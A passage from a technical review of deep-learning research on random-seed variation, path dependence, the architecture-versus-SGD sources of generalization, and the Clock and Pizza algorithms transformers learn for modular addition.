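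The fine-tuning seed mattered less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks with 14 seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance. They had chosen those seven to cover the whole range of scores, which inflates the figure. In a random sample of 43 networks with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 74%.

Starting weights alone did not explain why some seeds did well. Yang and Park took the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds and pretrained a network with every combination. A seed's original performance did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights.

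### Moving a representation from one network to another

Yang and Park suspected that the networks differed in their internal maps, so they ran a separate version of the experiment in which they changed the maps directly. They added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations during pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. Adding the coordinates of the wrong cities left accuracy at 17%, so the improvement came from the geometry and not just from marking each city with a consistent signal.

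They also copied the representation of one of the best networks, the teacher, into two of the worst. They continued to pretrain each poor network with an extra loss,

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the activation pattern after the fifth layer for a text x, and θ and θ_teacher are the two networks' weights. They kept this loss on during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor networks to copy the teacher's predictions of the next token, accuracy stayed near 7%, although the predictions became more alike. Two networks can thus behave almost identically on the pretraining data while only one has a representation that helps with a later task.

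In another test, Yang and Park penalized the networks for changing their representations during fine-tuning. Networks with poor maps then could not fit even the examples from within one region. In ordinary fine-tuning, these networks had fitted those examples by reshaping their maps, but the reshaping did not help them fit the mixed examples.

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia language models, which have ten public pretraining runs at each size. The models learned facts about invented people, such as the city where a person lives and the country that city is in. They then had to name the country for people they had never seen that question about. For the weakest 160-million-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning gave 22.2% accuracy. Holding a late layer close to the model's own original representation gave 25.6%, and pulling it towards a stronger model's representation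 gave 40.3%. Pulling an early layer towards the stronger model's representation gave no improvement over holding it in place.

These results are strong evidence that the representation matters, but they do not show that a seed is good or bad in itself. At the larger Pythia size, Yang and Park chose two teachers that scored well when fine-tuning penalized changes in representation. One of them scored only 30% in ordinary fine-tuning, the same as the weakest model. Whether a seed is lucky therefore depends partly on the training procedure. In the artificial world, copying recovered only part of the possible gain, and Yang and Park could not identify the property that makes a representation good.

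### Two algorithms for tracking a state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that transformers can differ in their algorithm as well as their representation. They trained models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give the objects' order after each one.

One solution, the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring rearrangements in each layer, so the model never has to work out the order of the objects step by step. With eight rearrangements, the first layer combines pairs, the second combines the pairs into fours, and the third combines the fours into one rearrangement equivalent to all eight. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements combined, so seven layers are enough for 100.

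The other solution, the parity-associative algorithm, first works out whether the whole sequence of rearrangements is odd or even. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of two-object swaps to make, and even otherwise. The sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd rearrangements, which a model can compute in a few layers, however long the sequence is. The result rules out half of the possible orders, or 60 of the 120 for five objects. The model then combines neighbouring rearrangements, as in the associative algorithm, to choose among the rest.

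To tell the two algorithms apart, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the parity from each layer. In parity models, the classifiers could read it from early layers, long before the full answer. In the others, they could read it only at the last layer or not at all. The researchers also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for part of the sequence to see whether the original answer returned. In the middle layers of parity models, this recovered some information about the answer but not its parity. These results are consistent with the proposed algorithms but do not prove that the models follow them exactly.

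Both types were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, but the associative models were generally more accurate on longer ones. On long sequences, the parity models could still give the right parity for some distance after they stopped getting the exact order right.

Some runs learned different algorithms when only the order of the training data differed. But the odds of learning each algorithm depended on the network's design and starting weights. Models with the GPT-2 design split roughly evenly between the associative and parity algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity algorithm if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect.

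Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by training it on another task first. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have tended to learn the associative algorithm. Models that first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents, where some rearrangements tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random sequences made no difference.

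All four views explain part of this result. No model learned to apply the rearrangements one at a time, so the task and the transformer design seem to have narrowed the choice to the other two algorithms. The type of transformer and the earlier training changed how likely a model was to learn each of those two, and for the GPT-2 models the seed often determined which one.

### High and low path dependence

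One explanation for variation between seeds is path dependence, in which what a network happens to learn early affects what it learns later. If an early feature already removes most of the loss, the gradients that would have built an alternative become small, and the alternative may never develop. If path dependence is high, training has several stable end points, and a small change early in training can determine which one the network reaches.

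On the opposite view, the order of learning hardly matters. Networks may begin with different rough solutions, but later training replaces them all with the same better one. Researchers could then predict the result from the task and a general bias, such as one toward simple functions, without following the course of training.

Evidence for low path dependence comes from "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They form at around the same point in training in transformers of many sizes. Some networks also change abruptly late in training, which could erase circuits that formed earlier. Not every change to the training path affects which solutions the models learn. When Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on short sequences before longer ones, two learned the associative algorithm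 and three learned the parity algorithm, much the same split as before.

The fine-tuned BERT models are one piece of evidence for high path dependence, and Yang and Park tested it more directly. They pretrained some networks on statements that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, so each network formed two separate maps. They then trained these networks on the missing relations before testing them on the angle task. Accuracy on mixed examples stayed at about 11%, and none of 25 runs passed the 20.5% threshold. The networks received the relations they needed too late to join the two maps.

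Researchers also disagree about what counts as path dependence. In a small demonstration, a network with 500 units per layer learned to separate two classes of points. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights during the first 100 steps led to a different boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. Some see this as high path dependence, because a brief early change had a lasting effect. Others reply that almost no random seed would have produced such a change, so the path makes little difference in ordinary training. Both can be right, because an experimenter can deliberately cause changes that rarely happen by chance.

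The level at which runs are compared matters even more. A stable loss is weak evidence about the mechanism a network has learned, although many researchers treat nearly equal losses across repeated runs as a sign of low path dependence. The accuracy of McCoy and colleagues' models varied by about one percentage point on the standard test but by 66 points on examples with swapped subjects and objects. Training can therefore have low path dependence in its loss but high path dependence in the representations or algorithms it produces.

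Whether early features persist affects how developers can check a model for safety. If they do, developers can look for unwanted tendencies during training and try to correct them before they become permanent, but two companies following nearly the same recipe may get different models. If later training replaces the early features, a check halfway through reveals little about the final model. In Yang and Park's experiment, the networks' ranking by fine-tuned score was largely settled before pretraining ended. They fine-tuned 266 networks from the point where each first reached the same pretraining loss, and the scores correlated at 0.84 with those after full pretraining. Because the losses were the same at that point, a check would have needed to examine the representations or try the fine-tuning to tell the networks apart.

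## How well networks generalize when gradient descent is taken away

Every trained network has both a design and a training procedure, so it is hard to tell which made it generalize. To test this, researchers can keep the design, draw the weights at random and save only the draws that fit the training data. If these networks do as well on new data as trained ones, gradient descent adds little to the design's own bias towards solutions that generalize. If they do worse, training accounts for the difference.

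In the two-weight example, with input (1, 2) and right answer 5, the network's design changes which solutions turn up most often in random draws. If a computer draws w₁ and w₂ evenly between 0 and 9 and keeps the pairs whose output is very close to 5, those pairs lie evenly along the line from (0, 2.5) to (5, 0), so w₁ is below 0.5 in 10% of them. If the network instead uses the squares of u₁ and u₂ as its weights, and the computer draws each u evenly between 0 and 3, the weights have the same range, but each has a one-in-three chance of being below 1 instead of one in nine. The pairs that fit are then concentrated near both ends of the line, and w₁ is below 0.5 in about 20% of them.

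The squares therefore create a mild bias toward sparse weights even without training. Gradient descent from tiny starting weights has a much stronger bias and always ends near (0, 2.5), while the random draws are just as likely to land near (5, 0).

### How often training and sampling reach the same function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for larger networks. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images and treated each list of 100 labels as one function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists, and a large enough network can produce any of them while fitting the training data perfectly.

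For each function f and training set S, they compared two probabilities. The first, P_SGD(f|S), is the probability that training ends at f. To estimate it, they trained a million networks from different random weights, stopped each one after the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

P_B(f|S) is the probability that random weights produce f, given that they fit the training data. For a function that fits, this is

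P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, and P(S) is the probability that they fit the training data at all. If random weights fit the data once in a million draws and produce f once in four million, P_B(f|S) is 0.25.

Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images would take too long, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Fixing the outputs for the training images leaves a normal distribution over the outputs for the test images, which a computer can sample directly. The researchers drew a million samples and used the sign of each output as the label.

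The two methods agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in each case, and the two methods' probabilities for a given function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the samples. Mingard and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the two sets of probabilities for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for LSTMs on film reviews, and with several other optimizers.

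They suggest that if a function takes up a huge share of all possible weights, training will also reach it from a huge share of starting points. The shares can differ by many powers of ten, so the optimizer's path would rarely reverse the ranking. If so, the match should weaken when the shares are more equal, and the match did weaken when they gave 20% of the training images random labels. The functions that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the trained networks made more than twice as many test errors (13.4% against 5.8%).

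### First-order and second-order effects

Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalize at all from the question of how engineers can improve a network that already generalizes. They explain the first by the network's design, which maps far more weight settings to some functions than to others. They call this a first-order effect and the influence of the optimizer and its settings a second-order effect, which bears on the second question.

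Second-order effects can still matter to an engineer. When the researchers trained the digit network with Adam on batches of 32, 128 and 512 images, the average test errors were 1.13%, 2.20% and 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. Design changes can have effects of a similar size. Adding a max-pooling step, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image, reduced a convolutional network's error on clothing images from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also made the most accurate function more likely under both random sampling and training.

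The evidence for the first-order claim depends on the approximation. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. For the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation, and the two probabilities then matched less closely. The small test set is also a limitation, and doubling it would roughly square the number of samples needed, for example from a million to a trillion.

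### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling the weights of finite networks. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until a network classifies all the training examples correctly. On very small training sets, its test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the data, those that generalize well take up much more of weight space than those that generalize poorly. SGD would then find them mainly because they are common.

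The number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the number of images. A random labelling of 16 images in two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct, and one of 32 images has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance. For larger problems, *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* uses gradient-free searches, such as changing one randomly chosen weight at a time by a fixed step. These searches test whether gradients are necessary, but not whether good solutions are common, because they do not sample evenly from the weights that fit the data.

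Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found that its starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and collected 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, close to the sampled networks' 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

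Large weights produce large outputs, which can stop training too early. For two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the output has magnitude 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the right class's output minus the wrong class's. The magnitude is 0.27 when z is 1 but only two billionths when z is 20. A network with large weights therefore almost stops learning once it has classified every example correctly, even if its decision boundary passes very close to some of them. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class the network predicts.

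Peleg and Hein also started SGD from sampled networks that already fitted the data perfectly. The networks' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Better solutions existed but were rare among the random fits, and SGD moved towards them. This is direct evidence against the volume hypothesis for training sets of this size.

### Separating width from depth

Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses. Since a network can lower its loss just by enlarging its weights, they first divided each network's output by a measure of its weight size. To calculate this measure, they took the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer and multiplied the results. Peleg and Hein argue that this measure treats wide networks differently from narrow ones. For example, a layer that passes on four inputs unchanged has a size of 2, and one that passes on 100 inputs unchanged has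 a size of 10, though neither makes the output respond more steeply to the input.

Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest change in output per change in input that they could find at any training or test image. At a fixed normalized loss, widening the sampled networks had seemed to improve their accuracy under the old measure but seemed to reduce it under the new one. Because the choice of measure reversed the result, they based their main conclusions on plain average test accuracy.

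Peleg and Hein varied LeNet's width from 269 to 43,746 weights for pairs of MNIST digits, and from 409 to 61,326 for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Most training sets had no more than 32 images. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference to how well the randomly sampled networks generalized, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest ones on CIFAR-10. The share of random networks that fitted the data also stayed about the same across widths. They found the same pattern in fully connected and residual networks, and in a check with 128 training images.

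Peleg and Hein also compared LeNet versions with two to five layers, which for MNIST had between 198 and 4,753 weights. Adding layers, by contrast, made sampled networks less accurate, while trained networks either became less accurate or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Since accuracy fell even without gradient descent, Peleg and Hein attribute the drop to the design. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they suspect that larger training sets would change the result for sampled networks too.

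The benefit of width depends on both the network's design and SGD. The researchers attribute it to SGD, but width is part of the design, and SGD gained from it only when they changed the design. Similarly, the preference for sparse solutions in the linear networks needed both squared weights and a small starting size.

### Larger training sets

Guess and check cannot show whether SGD's advantage persists as the training set grows. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a sampling method from physics, to study training sets of up to 600 images. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings. The algorithm estimates how many of these settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

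The algorithm estimates how common each combination is by moving through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It always accepts a flip that leads to a rarer combination, but if the new combination seems a thousand times more common than the current one, it accepts the flip only once in a thousand tries. This lets it reach perfect fits that random guessing would never find. The estimates improve until the algorithm visits all the combinations about equally often. The longest run took 645 hours.

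Pakman and colleagues tested three convolutional designs, with between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, on ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table gives test accuracies for the smallest design. For random weights, it gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly. The two gradient methods are adapted to weights of −1 and 1; one uses all the training images at every step, and the other uses small batches.

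| Training images | Random weights | All images at each step | Small batches (SGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The 12 comparisons cover three network designs, two datasets and two gradient methods. Gradient training's advantage shrank in all 12 as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew in four, but none of the increases exceeded the spread between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the design matters more as the amount of data grows.

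This could explain why earlier results disagreed. Pakman and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2026), which used larger training sets and found that the most common perfect fits often generalized at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

The trend is less clear if we compare ratios of errors instead of gaps in percentage points. With 30 training images, sampled networks of the smallest design made 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as networks trained on all the images at once. With 600 images, they made 2.2 times as many. By this measure, the advantage of training on all the images at once grew with more images for all three designs on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Even at 600 images, gradient training was ahead in every comparison, by 5 to 14 percentage points.

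Width also had a different effect here. Doubling the number of units in the hidden layer improved the sampled networks in five of six cases, by up to 2.4 points, while depth had mixed effects. Peleg and Hein's separation of width from depth may therefore hold only for some networks and datasets. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary-weight networks differ from those people normally train.

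### Why a random fit can generalize

Sampled networks did worse than trained ones in these experiments but still far better than guessing. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, explain how that can happen by counting the copies of a small network inside a large one. Suppose each weight can take one of five values, including zero, and we add a hidden unit with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is zero, the unit has no effect, so the incoming weights can take any of 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) combinations without changing the function. A function that needs the extra unit has far fewer copies, because those weights must take particular values.

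Earlier proofs relied on a limited set of values like this. With continuous weights, the chance of drawing exactly zero is nil, so Madhow and Wang count weights close to those of an exact copy and prove that small enough changes hardly affect the output. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and we draw a larger network of width W and depth D at random from those that fit n examples. The fraction of new inputs on which it is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance is then, with high probability, at most about

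wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights.

The result shows that gradient descent is not necessary for generalization when a small enough network explains the data and there are enough examples. Gradient descent may still help, since a trained network could do much better than the bound. The bound gets worse as W grows, so it cannot explain why wider trained networks generalized better.

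The argument depends on how a design maps weights to functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that guess and check still works after a change of loss function but fails with a design it calls an "unbiased learner". Its explanation is that ordinary networks with random weights already compute simple functions, which tend to generalize if they fit the data. Pakman and colleagues likewise regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of this simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation.

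### Looking inside untrained networks

All these experiments compare outputs, so they cannot show that sampled and trained networks use the same algorithm. Mingard and colleagues would treat two networks as one function if they assigned identical labels to the same 100 images, even if their hidden layers computed different things. The Gaussian process does not produce a finite network to examine.

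To look for the effect of design on representations, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*. They used two encoders for data from particle detectors. Each encoder turns a cloud of points, which record where particles passed and how much charge they left, into a list of 512 numbers. One was a convolutional ResNet with 21.4 million weights. The other, with 83,840 weights, was based on PointNet, which processes each point separately before combining the results.

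Wheeler and colleagues froze each encoder, either with random weights or after training on a simpler task, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the 512 numbers to identify types of particle or count tracks. The table shows the probe's accuracy on new events. Where they trained the encoder on two different tasks, the table gives the better result.

| Task | Always choosing the commonest class | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained | PointNet, untrained | PointNet, trained |
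|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles from magnesium-20 | 54.3% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| Particles from magnesium-21 | 56.3% | 85.2% | 95.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Tracks, oxygen beam | 48.2% | 60.1% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Tracks, boron beam | 51.7% | 52.1% | 64.3% | 87.2% | 89.9% |

The untrained PointNet encoder did better than the trained ResNet on every task, although it had less than 1% as many weights. Wheeler and colleagues compared 16 combinations of encoder, training task and test task. In all 16, an untrained encoder improved on guessing the most common class by more than training the encoder improved the score further. With a nonlinear probe, this was true in 14 of the 16.

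The result for all 16 linear comparisons depends on using macro-F1, a score averaged over the classes. With two equally common classes, always choosing the same one scores about 0.33, while tossing a coin scores about 0.5. On the boron task, the probe on the untrained ResNet scored 0.51 against a baseline of 0.34, so it appeared to have learned something even though its accuracy was at chance. With accuracy instead, the claim holds in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The comparisons are also not independent, because they share only eight results from untrained encoders.

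Even when the encoder is untrained, the probe still learns from labelled events. The "trained" encoders had been trained only on simpler tasks, so training them on the test task itself might have improved the scores more. When Wheeler and colleagues plotted the representations, the two designs arranged the same events very differently, even where their probes were about equally accurate.

The design's influence can persist through full training. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) measured how many nearest neighbours pairs of networks shared before and after pretraining. Pairs that shared more neighbours with random weights also tended to share more after pretraining, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision models and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text models. Models with similar designs may also have similar training recipes, so the correlation does not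 prove that the initial similarity caused the later one. But it makes similar representations weaker evidence for the task view. Before crediting the task with the similarity of two trained models, researchers need to know how similar the two models were before training.

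## Whether networks with different attention learn different algorithms for modular addition

Similarity scores cannot identify a network's algorithm, so researchers study tasks with known algorithms that they can look for inside a trained network. They often use modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. Hours on a clock face add with a modulus of 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock.

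*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small transformers tend to learn one algorithm for modular addition when they can learn their attention, and another when their attention is fixed. Fixing attention restricts the design, so the result looked like good evidence that restricting a network changes its algorithm. Two later papers, which share several authors, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. The disagreement is partly about measurements and partly about what counts as an algorithm.

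### Two ways to add on a dial

A transformer first looks up each input's embedding, a list of learned numbers. In many networks trained on modular addition, the embeddings contain circles, with the inputs spaced evenly around each one. With a modulus of p, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, the number of times you go around it when counting from 0 to p. On a 12-hour clock face, k is 1 and w is 30°. At the end, the network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

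The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in a transformer, adds the two angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so to add the angles it has to compute

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

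Both lines multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other. Zhong and colleagues argue that attention can do this, because it multiplies embeddings by weights that themselves depend on the inputs. The score for the answer c is then

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

For 8 + 6, the right answer scores 1, and its neighbours on the dial, 1 and 3, score 0.87.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The points for 8 and 6 average to a point in the direction of seven o'clock, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. Other pairs with the same answer, such as 1 + 1, also average to points on the line from one o'clock to seven o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the dial. The network can therefore get the answer by finding which pair of slices contains the average.

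It can do so by doubling the angle of the average. Twice 30° is 60°, and twice 210° is a full turn plus 60°, so both ends of the line point to two o'clock. ReLU units can double an angle t approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units together can compute an absolute value. The result is

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. For 8 and 6 it is |cos 30°|, or 0.87, so the right answer scores 0.87 and its neighbours score 0.75.

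### How several circles help with opposite numbers

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The points for 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do the points for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The extra factor is zero for both pairs, so every answer gets the same score. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but when they are nearly opposite, the answers' scores are so close together that a small error can change the result.

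Networks reduce the problem by adding scores from several circles with different frequencies. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, which had a modulus of 59, mainly used circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers 26 apart are nearly opposite on the first circle, where their factor is 0.03, but their factors on the other two circles are 0.53 and 0.34.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the embeddings' principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Two components make one circle. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right.

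The network also had three "accompanying" circles, on which every number sits at twice its angle on a main circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 would both sit at 60° on such a circle, and 2 and 8 would both sit at 120°, so the two averages would no longer coincide. An accompanying circle adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the scores. If this term has a weight of 0.4, for example, the overall factor is 0.6 for equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers a quarter of the circle apart and 0.4 for opposite ones. Without it, these factors would be 1, 0.71 and 0. The accompanying circles seem to help mainly early in training. By the end, the network was still 99.7% accurate without them.

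### Changing how much attention a network can learn

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 58. Their Model A gives both inputs constant, equal attention, and Model B learns its attention in the usual way. They identify Model A as a Pizza network and Model B as a Clock network, though one sentence in the paper swaps the labels.

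Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, tests whether small changes to the two embeddings affect a score in the same way. The score's slopes with respect to the two embeddings are equal if it depends only on their sum, but if it depends on their product, each slope depends on the other embedding. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two lists of slopes, which is 100% when they point in the same direction. The average was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

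The second measure, distance irrelevance, is based on the score a network gives the right answer. In a Pizza network, this score depends on how far apart the two inputs are, so it should vary little among pairs with the same difference. Zhong and colleagues divided the average standard deviation within such groups by the standard deviation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

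They then varied the design continuously between the two models. They replaced the learned attention weights M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones and α is the "attention rate". A rate of 0 gives Model A and a rate of 1 gives Model B. Among networks with circular embeddings and perfect accuracy on new pairs, low rates mostly gave Pizzas and high rates mostly gave Clocks, with a sharp transition between them.

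Zhong and colleagues also varied the width of the network from 32 to 512, and found that wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they switched to the Clock. They attribute this to the fully connected layers, which become more capable as the network widens, while each attention weight is still a single number. Fully connected layers can easily compute absolute values, which the Pizza needs, but have more difficulty with multiplication.

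Attention rate and width are both part of the design, so these results support the design view. But design alone did not determine the algorithm. At a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues found a Pizza network with fully learned attention "after several tries". They suggest that networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one network with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

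The results also cover only the networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the networks at each depth from two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

Both measures have weaknesses. Constant attention passes on the sum of the two embeddings, plus an extra copy of the second. Unless the network relies on that extra copy, its slopes will be nearly symmetric whatever it has learned, so Model A's 99.37% mostly reflects its design. Distance irrelevance would have no variation to measure in a perfect Clock, which would give the right answer the same score for every pair. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes how its scores depart from the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues noticed that these scores varied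 with the sum of the inputs, and they suspect that the network's last step is imperfect.

### Clock-like scores from a network with fixed attention

The Clock and Pizza formulas are hard to tell apart because they produce similar scores. For a single circle and all possible inputs, the Clock formula explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in scores that follow the Pizza formula exactly. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that circle's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This is good evidence that the isolated circles use the Pizza algorithm, but the whole network can behave differently.

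Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the fully connected layer of a constant-attention network doubles angles. Each hidden unit responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase, φ, a shift that determines where on the circle it responds most strongly. Its outgoing weights have almost exactly twice that phase. When many units have evenly spread phases, the sum of their outputs approximates the integral

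∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

over all phases from −π to π. Each unit contributes one narrow rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles matched the integral with an average error of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

This confirms the angle-doubling step of the Pizza algorithm. But when Yip and colleagues fitted the network's final scores, the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance and the Clock formula 98%. They traced the difference to a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, in most units. This wave adds a term of the same form as an accompanying circle, and so raises the right answer's score for nearly opposite numbers. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. For the contribution of the |x| terms alone, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and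 the Clock formula 85%.

A network can therefore double angles as the Pizza algorithm requires and still produce scores that look like a Clock's. The second wave at twice the main frequency also appeared in about 84% of the units in 150 more networks trained with other seeds, so the effect is not limited to one network.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

If Clock-like scores can come from Pizza-like steps, the two algorithms may be versions of the same one. McCracken and colleagues argue for this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, using the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For instance, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. The sum 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and so does the number 2, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12.

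Circles can supply these remainders. On a 12-number dial, a circle with frequency 4 puts 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the same point, so a unit that responds to one part of the circle can detect a number's remainder after division by 3. A circle with frequency 3 does the same for division by 4. The numbers that share a point form a coset, like the blocks in the coset account of group multiplication.

This is impossible with a prime modulus such as 59, because every circle puts the 59 numbers at 59 different points. But numbers that are far apart in ordinary counting can be neighbours on a circle. With frequency 17, counting up by seven makes two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn, so 0, 7, 14 and 21 are next to each other. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours an approximate coset. A unit that responds to an approximate coset narrows down the answer only roughly, but combining units from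 several circles can identify a single number.

They also prove how many frequencies this takes. They treat the score of each answer as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then beats every other one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a modulus of 59, a probability of 90% and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In trained networks with fixed attention, with learned attention and with no attention at all, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, all these designs preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

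McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of the same search program that store their data differently. They use "algorithm" to mean the whole network's strategy, whereas earlier researchers used it to mean the circuit for a single frequency.

This strategy is broadly defined, however. Any run of neighbours on a circle counts as an approximate coset, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every unit with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem about cosets. Networks made of such units will therefore nearly always fit the description, whatever else they do. The testable claims are that units respond in waves, that networks need few frequencies, and that they tend to use exact cosets rather than approximate ones where exact ones exist.

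Even within this account, the designs differ in their later layers. In fully connected networks, McCracken and colleagues could describe the units in every layer as a wave in a plus a wave in b, and replacing the units with these descriptions did not reduce accuracy. In transformers, this worked well only in the first layer, and describing later layers also required waves in the sum a + b.

### A disc for added inputs and a torus for separate ones

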